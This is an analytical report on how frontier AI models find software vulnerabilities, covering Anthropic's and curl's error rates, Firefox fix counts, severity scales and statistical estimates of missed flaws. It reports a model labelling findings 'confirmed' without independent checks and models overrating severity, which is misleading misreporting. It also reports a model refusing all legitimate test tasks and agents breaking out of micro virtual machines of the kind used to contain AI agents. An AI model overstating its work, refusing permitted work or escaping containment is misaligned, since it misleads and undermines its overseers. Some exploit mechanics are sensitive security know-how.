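Anthropic has published error rates for a much larger search. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those. According to Anthropic, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

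Anthropic sends the findings that look most serious to reviewers first, so the 1,752 checked findings were not a random sample of the model's output. It does not say how it chose them from the 6,202. It still applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be high or critical. That estimate is right only if the 4,450 unchecked findings hold up as often as the checked ones. If they hold up half as often, the total is about 2,500.

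In Anthropic's (2026) updated count, its models had produced 37,966 suspected flaws by 2 November. The firms had reviewed about one in six of these (6,376) and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. The newer figures cover several Claude models and every level of severity, so the rise from 90.6% doesn't show that Mythos Preview became more accurate.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "real" broadly enough to include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. The rate therefore measures how often a reported bug exists, not how often it is new or useful to an attacker. Carlini's team had a final copy of the model check whether each report was "real and interesting". If the later scans did the same, the reviewers never saw many of the false alarms. The rate also leaves out flaws that the models overlooked.

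Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, doubted the rate for another reason. About five months into Project Glasswing, he counted 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries in Anthropic's public ledger and only 202 fixed ones (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). This is weaker evidence than it looks because a withdrawal need not mean a false alarm. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it repeats a known issue or when someone edits its details.

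### What curl's maintainers found

A report can describe a program's behaviour correctly and still be wrong to call it a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, signed up for access to Mythos Preview but never received it, so someone else scanned curl's 178,000 lines for him. The resulting report, sent in May, listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg writes that his security team spent some hours reviewing them and accepted only one as a vulnerability, which they rated low. Of the other four, three were false positives that described shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug.

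The word "confirmed" came from the model. According to the report's note on method, the main session checked each candidate by rereading the source code, so the finding had no independent grader of the kind that Netskope used. Running the code would probably not have prevented the three false positives, however. If a function is documented to behave oddly in certain conditions, a test will show the odd behaviour, but a reviewer has to know how the software is meant to behave to tell whether that is a flaw.

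Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools. Those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy bugs were gone. He praised the report's other findings, about twenty bugs, for including hardly any false positives. As Stenberg acknowledged, one scan of an unusually well-tested program can't establish how good the model is.

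A larger batch arrived in November with better evidence. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans important open-source projects, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities along with programs to reproduce them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg reports that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The patch suggested for the remaining one would have introduced the flaw it was meant to fix.

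Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, close to the share that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed in May. But only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Those standards had become stricter because the maintainers, exhausted by the number of reports, had begun to treat far-fetched cases as plain bugs. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with only about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in the year.

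In September, the same service had found a much worse flaw, which Stenberg ranks among curl's most serious in a long time. His team rated it high rather than critical. An attacker would need an unlikely combination of conditions to run code through it, and an attempt would most likely cause a crash.

### How severity scales work

Many public ratings use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and anything lower above zero is low. The score adds a number for how easily an attacker can use the flaw to a number for the damage, and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. For a flaw whose damage stays within the vulnerable component, the formulas are:

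- Ease = 8.22 × route × complexity × account × user action
- Damage = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − secrecy) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability))

Each answer has a fixed weight in the score. The flaw in the image library from earlier would score much higher in the photo service than in the internal archive. Suppose strangers can upload files to the photo service, and an overlong title lets them run their own commands on its server. In the archive, suppose only an administrator working on the archive's own machine can add outside images. The library runs there in a sealed compartment, so the worst outcome is that the archive stops working.

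| Question | Photo service | Internal archive |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | The internet (0.85) | The machine itself (0.55) |
| How complex is the attack? | Simple (0.77) | Simple (0.77) |
| What account does the attacker need? | None (0.85) | Administrator (0.27) |
| Must another user do something? | No (0.85) | No (0.85) |
| How much secret data could leak? | All of it (0.56) | None (0) |
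| How much data could the attacker alter? | All of it (0.56) | None (0) |
| Could the service stop working? | Yes (0.56) | Yes (0.56) |
| Ease + damage | 3.89 + 5.87 | 0.80 + 3.60 |
| Score | 9.8, critical | 4.4, medium |

The faulty line is the same in both products. CVSS gives the flaw a general base score, which each organisation can adjust for its own circumstances. But none of its questions cover the chat program in the earlier example, which rejects long titles before it calls the library. No attacker can reach the flaw there, so the company needs to decide separately whether the flaw is reachable before it scores anything.

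Published scores can be based on poor guesses about such facts. In June 2026 curl announced a flaw in libcurl, the version of curl that programmers build into other software. libcurl can keep using memory it has already released, but only in programs that set an extremely rarely used option and then make particular calls in a particular order. curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) rates the flaw low.

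Red Hat's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) gives the same flaw a draft score of 4.7. Red Hat assumed that an attacker needs an account on the machine and conditions that are hard to meet, and can only cause a crash. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 9.8. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) shows the assumptions behind that score, which include a simple attack over the network with no account. Those assumptions fit the worst flaws of this type better than this one. OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-10536* (2026) lists the 9.8 next to Ubuntu's own rating of low. The curl team has given up on CVSS and uses its own judgement to pick one of four levels, as Stenberg explains on daniel.haxx.se.

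Mozilla rates a flaw's severity mainly by what the victim has to do. A flaw is rated high if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. It is moderate if the victim would also have to take unusual and complex steps, and low if it is merely annoying, like a safe crash. Critical flaws are technically no worse than high ones, but they are already public or being used by attackers. Mozilla generally doesn't build an exploit before rating a flaw. It rates certain memory errors high from the crash alone, assuming that somebody could exploit them with enough effort. Of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low.

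This saves time, and no dangerous flaw gets a low rating just because the tester failed to exploit it. However, some flaws rated high may be nearly useless to an attacker. For example, the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the intended memory, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, replaces a severity score with a decision about how urgently to act. The decision is based on whether an exploit is public or in use, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much depends on the affected system. For example, the public database GCVE lists a curl flaw that could send a login token to the wrong server. Its SSVC ratings are a public proof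 of concept, an attack that could be automated, and partial impact, and its CVSS score is 5.3.

For a product that hasn't launched, testers have to adjust both scales somewhat and rate what would happen after launch. Attackers can't yet be exploiting the product, except through flaws in components it shares with other products, so SSVC's question about exploitation is of little use and Mozilla's critical level rarely applies.

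### Why models rate flaws too high

Two wrong assumptions can greatly inflate a flaw's score. Suppose a flaw gives complete control of a program, but only to an administrator already working on the machine that runs it. Its CVSS score is 6.7, or medium. If the model rates the flaw as though anyone on the internet could use it without an account, the score becomes 9.8.

Okta's engineers saw mistakes of this kind. Guillardoy and Nickels write that the models regularly overestimated the importance of findings, for example by assuming that code was open to the internet when Okta had not set it up that way. The models lacked information about such settings, and engineers who knew the real setup lowered the ratings. Okta left triage entirely to people for any finding that might be listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

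Estimates of how often models overrate a flaw's severity vary with who checks the ratings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and came within one level in 98%. The May figures partly addressed Schneier and Lie's complaint about missing false-alarm rates, but they also showed less agreement on severity. Of the 1,587 real flaws the model rated high or critical, reviewers moved 493, or 31%, to a lower level.

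Maintainers agreed even less with Claude's severity ratings. Garrity looked at the findings in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. He suspected that the model was making a generic judgement without expert instructions, but he couldn't confirm this because the ledger omits the answers behind each score.

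These figures come from different sets of findings, so they don't measure quite the same thing. Maintainers probably know more than an outside firm about how people use their software. But they also have a reason to rate flaws low, since a serious flaw means urgent work, and curl openly raised its threshold. So I would not treat the maintainers' 51.3% as the true share, though the direction is the same in every comparison.

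People also overrate the flaws they find themselves. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem, and that human bug reporters also struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability.

Flaws with low ratings can still be dangerous because Mythos Preview can combine small flaws into one serious attack, as Cloudflare saw. Three of the four flaws that Netskope confirmed in its Windows client may combine similarly. A scale that rates each flaw separately doesn't capture this, so a company that discards everything below "high" before looking for combinations may discard flaws that together allow a serious attack.

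## What the tests have found and missed

Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, has published the most detailed results so far. It has reported how many security bugs it fixed each month and, for April 2026, who or what found them. Most other companies have published one total or one striking example. The most detailed results for networks come from simulations.

### Firefox from February to April

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic spent two weeks searching Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). The researchers sent Mozilla 112 bugs in total, so most were presumably ordinary mistakes that an attacker couldn't use. Anthropic counts the 22 vulnerabilities under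 Firefox 148, which Mozilla (2026) released on 24 February.

Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its existing fuzzing systems. In the first experiments, Opus 4.6 looked for ways out of Firefox's sandbox. Firefox runs each website's code in a process with few permissions, so a malicious page that takes over this process still can't read the user's files. A sandbox escape is a flaw that lets an attacker get from this process into the more privileged parent process, which handles tasks like reading files. Mozilla's engineers watched the early runs live and adjusted the prompts. Once the runs went well, the engineers started many at once on temporary machines, with each machine assigned one file.

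Throughout 2025, Mozilla had fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month. The figure rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026. In April, with Mythos Preview in the pipeline, it reached 423. These bugs came from several sources:

| Source | Bugs fixed in April | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 64% |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other versions | About 37 | 9% |
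| Other models in the same pipeline | About 37 | 9% |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | About 37 | 9% |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 | 10% |

Mozilla gave exact numbers only for the first and last rows and said the other 111 bugs split roughly into thirds. On these figures, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423 bugs, or nearly three quarters.

Older methods, including fuzzing and outside reports, also led to about 78 fixes, around three times the total for a typical month in 2025. Mozilla had noticed a significant rise in reports from outsiders, some of whom were probably using AI models. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to how many fixes Mozilla would have made in April without Mythos Preview.

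Many of the bugs had been in Firefox for years. One, in the code for captions on web forms, was 15 years old, and another, in a system for transforming documents, was 20. April's total therefore reflects how fast Mozilla was fixing old flaws and is a poor guide to how fast its programmers were adding new ones.

Some of the flaws needed combinations of inputs that a fuzzer is unlikely to try. For example, a cell in a web table can span several rows, and Firefox stored the number of rows in 16 bits, which can hold at most 65,535. It normally reduced larger numbers to fit. But a page can also set the number to zero, which tells the browser to extend the cell to the last row. A page that used zero and then added more than 65,535 rows bypassed the limit and overflowed the 16 bits. Although the page that triggers the flaw is tiny, fuzzers had missed it for years because they would have had to try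 zero and an extremely long table together. A reader who knows what zero means can work out that such a table would cause an overflow.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high-severity, but a single such flaw usually can't compromise Firefox, because an attacker also has to escape the sandbox and get past the operating system's own protections. Several of the examples Mozilla published are sandbox escapes, which are useful only to someone who has already taken over a sandboxed process. To imitate such an attacker, Mozilla let the model rewrite Firefox's source code, as long as the altered code ran only inside that process.

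### Why the later Firefox figures are hard to compare

Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026) lists 42 flaws for 16 June. This figure is hard to compare with April's total because Mozilla at the time grouped many of the bugs its own staff had found under single entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Firefox 150 had three such entries, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. That is more than 271 because it includes bugs that Mozilla found by other means. The 42 entries in June may also have stood for many more bugs, so the number of bugs may have fallen less than these counts suggest.

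Mozilla has since stopped grouping them and now gives every bug its own advisory, according to its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158*, published on 13 October 2026. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla did so because it anticipated a possible change in the catalogue's rules. They also warn that catalogue counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to list the vulnerabilities they find themselves.

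Firefox 159 followed on 27 October with 167 security fixes. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 as high, 52 as moderate and 7 as low. The 65% rated high is almost the same share as among the flaws Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150.

Catalogue entries rose sharply from Firefox 150 to Firefox 159, although Mozilla fixed fewer bugs in the later version (167, compared with at least 316). Comparing bugs per version can also mislead, because Mozilla was releasing a new version every two weeks by October, so each one had less time to collect fixes. The 167 also come from only one of October's two main versions, while the 423 for April cover every release that month.

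In November, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws. Mozilla rated them all high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The model also showed that 30 known bugs were more serious than Mozilla had thought.

The 81 and the 167 probably overlap, so adding them would be a mistake. OpenAI announced its total nine days after Firefox 159 came out, and said Mozilla had begun fixing the flaws soon after receiving the reports. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) repeats, without checking it, a report that the Firefox 159 advisory credits OpenAI. The fixes may have started earlier, since the Firefox 158 advisory credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with reporting at least six high-severity flaws, mostly in the part of the browser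 that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages.

The size of the overlap is unclear because Mozilla's advisories list who reported each flaw but not the tools they used. Burnett's six flaws may be among the 81, or she may have found them with another model. Of the first 20 flaws in the Firefox 158 advisory, nine are credited only to Mozilla, so a fuzzer, an engineer or any of several models could have found them. There is therefore no breakdown for October like Mozilla's for April, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the autumn's work came from unreleased models.

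### What other companies have counted

In May, about a month into Project Glasswing, Anthropic announced that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Most partners had found hundreds each. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

The partners probably found the 10,000 flaws themselves, although elsewhere in the same announcement Anthropic credits them to "we and our approximately 50 partners". If the total included the 6,202 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in open-source projects, that would leave fewer than 80 per partner on average, yet most partners found hundreds. Anthropic does not say whether the partners' engineers or the model rated the 10,000 flaws, and a model's ratings tend to be too high.

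HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, searched its own code with Mythos 5 in July. Its chief product officer, Nidhi Aggarwal, mentions "hundreds of findings" in *Project Glasswing: What We Learned Running a Frontier Model on Our Own Codebase* but gives no exact number. The published totals differ in both what the testers searched and what they counted:

| Who searched | What they searched | Result |
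|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Firefox 150 | 271 vulnerabilities, 180 of them high |
| Cloudflare | Its most critical systems | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical |
| HackerOne | Its own code, over a few weeks | "Hundreds of findings" |
| About 50 Glasswing partners | Their own software, over about a month | More than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic | More than 1,000 open-source projects | 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of them high or critical by the model's rating |

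None of these totals comes with the number of lines searched or the computing time used, so they can't show whose software is safest. Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty repositories. If the 2,000 bugs come from those, each repository had about 40 on average, eight of them serious. But repositories may range from a small tool to a huge server program, and a high count may only mean that the company searched hard.

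Anthropic describes the results at three other large partners only in general terms. One Palo Alto Networks release included more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing "for some time". Patch counts are an even less precise measure of what the tests found than flaw counts, because one patch can fix several bugs and some patches may fix bugs reported earlier.

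The clearest example for Google's Chrome comes from OpenAI, whose researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes the pair as a way out of the browser's sandbox, but OpenAI specifies the "heap sandbox", which only confines memory errors to a part of V8's own memory. An attacker who gets past it still has to escape from the restricted process around the web page. Google has fixed the problem.

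*Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 28 October 2026) reported 52 fixes in a Chrome update, four of them for critical flaws, and 167 in Firefox 159. Firefox's total is about three times Chrome's, but the two are hard to compare because Mozilla had just begun to list every bug separately, and some browser makers give no catalogue entry to the flaws they find themselves.

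Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library with a reputation for security. Billions of devices use the library to check whether a website is genuine. The model built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a site's identity, so a fake bank page would have looked legitimate to a customer. wolfSSL's developers have since fixed the flaw.

### A flaw made of three safe changes

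On its first run over HackerOne's code, Mythos 5 found a critical flaw of a kind that lets an attacker run commands on a company's server. Three changes to the code, by different programmers, had combined to create it:

1. The first change added code that receives a name and runs the function with that name. A fixed list limited which names could get there, so an attacker couldn't choose a dangerous one.
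2. The second added a filter to a new version of the analytics feature. The filter accepted any text, which did no harm there.
3. The third tidied up the program by merging the two pieces of code. Free text from the filter could now reach the code that runs functions by name, without passing through the fixed list.

A reviewer who saw only one of these changes would have had little reason to object. Aggarwal calls this problem "compositional risk" and argues that ordinary code review can't catch it, because reviewers judge each change separately. She says the model found where the assumption had failed by tracing the code's history through years of changes by different authors.

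The history may have been less necessary for finding the flaw than this suggests. The program already contained all three changes when Mythos 5 read it, so anyone who traced the filter's text through the current code could have found the flaw. Aggarwal acknowledges that conventional whole-program analysis tools had a better chance than reviewers, although these tools often can't determine which function a name will select. The history mainly explains how careful programmers made the mistake.

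Tests before release that check only the lines an update changes can miss flaws like the one at HackerOne. A scan of the third change there could have caught the flaw only if the model also read the older code on both sides of the merger. This matters for plans like Mozilla's, which was to scan each patch as it enters Firefox. Mozilla expected this to work at least as well as scanning whole files.

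HackerOne fixed the flaw in under 48 hours. No attacker could have used it at the time, because the way the company ran the software happened to prevent that. "Critical" describes what the flaw could have done if somebody had changed that setup, and Aggarwal says such a change might have happened on any day.

### Tests of networks

Finding one flaw is often just the first step in attacking a network. The attacker still has to get in, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and reach something valuable. Companies publish less about tests of their networks than about tests of their code, since describing a network's weaknesses would help intruders.

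*Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reported that testing of Mythos had found flaws in classified US systems. The finding suggests that large security budgets don't prevent such flaws. But outsiders can't examine the systems, so they can't check how serious the flaws were or whether a foreign attacker could have reached them.

OpenAI has tested its own infrastructure with agents based on GPT-6 Cyber and other models. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), the agents combined several vulnerabilities to break out of micro virtual machines, which are small simulated computers that isolate a program from the rest of the real machine. Companies use similar barriers to contain AI agents during tests, so this result concerns the safety of the tests as well as the product.

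Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, allow fairer comparisons because every model faces the same network. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10.

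How well such a result applies to a real company depends on the conditions of the simulation. For example, if nobody defends the simulated network, an attack can continue even if it would set off alarms in a real company.

A company that tests its own network can also choose the conditions. It may start the model inside the network, as Cloudflare does in some tests, or tell its security staff not to intervene. It then learns how well its passwords, settings and internal barriers would hold back an attacker. It needs a separate exercise, with the staff working as normal, to find out whether they would notice an attack in time.

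### How much of the gain came from the model

Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times the 22 that Anthropic's researchers had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic cites this comparison, but the model was only one of the differences. Anthropic's researchers found the 22 in a two-week project, whereas Mozilla used its own pipeline, which its engineers had tuned to Firefox and ran on many machines at once.

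Mozilla reports that better models improved every part of the process, from finding a bug to explaining it, but it does not compare Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the same pipeline, on the same code, with the same amount of computing. Without that comparison, readers can't measure the effect of the model alone. The roughly 37 bugs that other models found in April don't show it either, because Mozilla does not say how long those models ran, and any model that searches after another can only add the bugs the first one left behind.

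The harness clearly made a difference of its own. Mozilla's early experiments, in which models only read the code, failed because of false alarms, and the company says that harnesses that let a model write and run tests "completely changed" this. The models also improved a great deal in the meantime, so it's impossible to say exactly how much of the improvement came from the harness. But Opus 4.6, running in Mozilla's harness, was already finding many complex, previously unknown flaws before Mythos Preview arrived.

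HackerOne came closer to isolating the model's effect. It compared Mythos with earlier models in two separate harnesses to make sure the result didn't come from a quirk of one setup. Mythos found more vulnerabilities, and more sophisticated ones. Aggarwal says the gain was in recall, the share of existing flaws that a search finds, while the share of reports that were correct was similar. Recall is hard to measure in real code because nobody knows how many flaws the code contains, and she doesn't explain how the company estimated it.

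In OpenAI's Linux test, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol had built 166 with the same harness. This is strong evidence that the newer model is better at exploiting flaws. It doesn't show that the newer model finds nearly six times as many new ones, because the test supplied the vulnerabilities. If the older model refused some of the tasks, differences in what the models were allowed to do would explain part of the gap.

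Refusals affected the results of another OpenAI test, which required attacks based on flaws in three widely used programs, GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, with Daybreak Blue access, refused all of them. The gap was far smaller in a test on web applications without their source code, which both models attempted. GPT-6 Cyber had a success rate of 40.3% and GPT-6 Astra 32%.

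The number of bugs fixed also depends on staffing. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's campaign, and others checked reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla could not have fixed 423 bugs in a month without them, although their work does not explain how the models found the flaws. A company with the same model but only two engineers working on the results would probably fix far fewer.

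A company can also fix many vulnerabilities without an unreleased model. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to help patch more than 2,100 of them. Anthropic acknowledges that public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they are weaker at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting what they find. Building a harness probably matters more at first than getting the newest model for a company that has never used AI to search for flaws.

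### Defences that held and flaws that models miss

Mozilla also found in its harness logs that Mythos Preview had tried many times to escape Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which many JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. An attacker who alters a prototype changes every object that relies on it. Security researchers had escaped the sandbox several times in recent years by altering prototypes in the parent process, and Mozilla responded by freezing these prototypes by default so that nothing can change them. The model's attempts failed because of the freeze.

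This is better evidence than a search that reports no flaws, because the logs show that the model found the right place and tried to attack it. It also supports removing a whole type of flaw, which was Mozilla's reason for the freeze. Other barriers did less well. Firefox keeps some outside libraries in a separate compartment called RLBox, and the model escaped through a gap in the checks on data leaving it.

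A model sometimes flags a real flaw and then dismisses it. HackerOne keeps a separate record of cases in which the model flagged a problem and later dismissed it. Engineers can review these cases to see whether the checking step is removing false alarms or real vulnerabilities, which they couldn't tell from the final report alone.

In May, Mythos Preview found only a low-severity vulnerability in curl. Four months later, Anthropic's scanning service found the serious one. The first scan probably missed this flaw, unless it was added to the code after May. The two scans differed in setup and possibly in model, so a weaker search could explain the miss as easily as a weaker model.

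Less is known about how well the models work on unusual software. The best-documented results come from browsers, Linux, well-known libraries and large technology companies, whose code is either public or resembles public code. Schneier and Lie expected models to do worse on medical devices, factory controls and regional banking systems. None of the published counts covers such systems separately, so they can't show whether Schneier and Lie were right. The Firefox results may not carry over to a hospital supplier's product.

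The way testers prove flaws also affects which kinds appear in the totals. Mozilla asks the model for a test that demonstrates the bug, which favours memory errors, but models can find other kinds too. In Firefox, Mythos Preview found that the parent process would open a wallpaper image sent by a process it should not trust. Mozilla notes that the reasoning needed to find such a flaw is hard to automate, because it depends on what each process is allowed to send to the others.

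Mistakes in configuration and business rules are even harder for a model to find. Suppose an online shop lets customers cancel an order after it has been refunded, and then refunds them again. The program doesn't crash, and every line may do what its programmer intended. A model can recognise the mistake only if it knows, or guesses, that the shop means to refund each order once. To find configuration mistakes, it also needs access to the live settings.

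Some attacks don't need a flaw in the software. At one of the banks in Project Glasswing, a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to set up a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer, but searching the bank's code would not have prevented the attempt. The weakness was in how the bank checks that a request comes from its customer, so a tester would have to examine that procedure as well as the software.

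## What an empty result shows

A model that searches a product for flaws eventually stops reporting new ones. The company then has to decide whether to pay for more runs or treat the product as tested. No search can prove that a large program is free of vulnerabilities, but statistical methods can estimate how much a search may have missed. These estimates rely on assumptions that AI searches often violate.

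Testers had to decide how much searching was enough long before AI models did the searching. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, or how much risk of an undiscovered flaw was acceptable. The company told him its researchers decided mostly from experience.

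### A hundred runs without a finding

If a company runs the same search 100 times, each time in a fresh session, and each run has a chance *p* of finding a flaw, the chance that all 100 runs find nothing is (1 − *p*)^100. If *p* were 3%, that chance would be a little under 5%. A company that finds nothing in 100 runs and accepts a 5% risk of error can therefore rule out any *p* above about 3%. In general, after *n* independent runs with no finding, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

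The 3% limit applies to a single run, and attackers can make as many runs as they can pay for. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 runs would expect about 30 to succeed and is practically certain that at least one will.

The product may still be at risk even if the true chance is far below the limit. If *p* is 0.3%, there is about a 74% chance that all 100 of the company's runs find nothing, and about a 95% chance that at least one of the attacker's 1,000 runs succeeds. To show with the same 95% confidence that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, the company would need about 58,400 empty runs. Anthropic's researchers paid a little under $20 a run when they searched OpenBSD, and at that price the test would cost more than $1 million.

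The rule also needs runs that are independent and alike. In the OpenBSD search, each agent started from a different file, so a typical file got very few tries. After one empty run, the 95% limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. A harness like Cloudflare's also breaks the assumption, because it uses notes from earlier runs to decide where later ones look. That improves coverage, but the runs are no longer repeats of one test. Refusals don't count as runs, so if the model declined the task in 40 of the 100 sessions, the limit rises from 3% to 5%.

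A run that finds nothing is evidence only about the kinds of flaw the test can detect. Böhme points out that a fuzzer may trigger an attack that gives an ordinary user extra privileges without reporting it, because nothing in its setup detects such attacks.

A model may also stop before it has found all the flaws in the code it has just read. *Beyond Single Bugs*, a study from December 2025, tested models on files with one, three, five or nine flaws. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, found 91% of the flaws in C files that had one and 44% in C files that had five. In files with nine flaws, models typically found three or four. These models are far weaker than the ones companies now use, and newer ones may keep searching for longer. Either way, a company can easily fix what the first search found and then search the same file again.

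### Estimating what two searches missed

Two searches of the same product are more informative than one, because their overlap gives a hint of how much both missed. Ecologists count animals this way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one search finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The first search found 30 of the second one's 50 flaws, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws in the product, then its 60 flaws are 60% of the total, and the total is 100:

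60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the two searches found 80 different flaws (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain unseen.

The method has been used in software before. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a review of ten years of research on its use in software inspections, and VSAT, a recent project that applies it to security audits by language models.

The weak step is the one from 60% of the second search's flaws to 60% of all flaws. It holds only if the flaws that one search finds are no easier for the other search than the rest. In practice some flaws are easy for everyone. Suppose the product really has 200 flaws, 40 of them easy and 160 hard:

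| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the product | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| First search finds | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Second search finds | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Both find | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Both miss | 1 | 119 | 120 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100 flaws with 20 unseen. But 120 are actually unseen, nearly all of them hard to find. The overlap was large and the estimate low because the same flaws were easy for both searches to find, even though neither search influenced the other.

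The estimate can also come out too high if a company tells two searches to look at different parts of the code, because they then overlap less than chance would predict. If they don't overlap at all, the formula divides by zero.

False alarms also distort the result, so a company has to check the findings before counting them. The estimate of unseen flaws drops from 20 to 15 if both searches add the same ten false alarms, and rises to 40 if each adds ten of its own. Separate searches do sometimes raise the same false alarm. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) tested models on small JavaScript projects. One project contained a harmless test function that resembled a database query, and models reported it as a way to attack a database in all 25 runs.

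Running the same model twice is the easiest way to get two searches, but probably the worst for estimating how many flaws were missed. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran one scanner twice in each of 24 configurations and counted only flaws with outside confirmation. Of the flaws that at least one run found, both runs found between 35% and 83%, depending on the model. If the two runs found equal numbers of flaws, capture-recapture would give an estimate of about 23% of flaws missed for the model with the lowest overlap, and less than 1% for the model with the highest.

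Those estimates can't be right for the code as a whole. All the configurations together found 265 flaws, and the best one, which used the model GLM-5.3, found 160 of them in its two runs. A model with an 83% overlap, which was estimated to have found nearly everything, had therefore missed about 40% of the flaws or more. It had probably found nearly everything that it could find with that scanner.

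### The chance that the next finding is new

A third method is based on how often the same flaws recur. Alan Turing and his assistant I.J. Good invented it during the Second World War, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains it through their work on German naval codes.

Suppose a company has collected 200 confirmed reports from many searches of one product. They describe only 90 different flaws, 30 of which appear in just one report each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new flaw is 30/200, or 15%. This is because any of the 200 reports could have arrived last, and the last one would have been new only if it described one of the 30 flaws that appear once.

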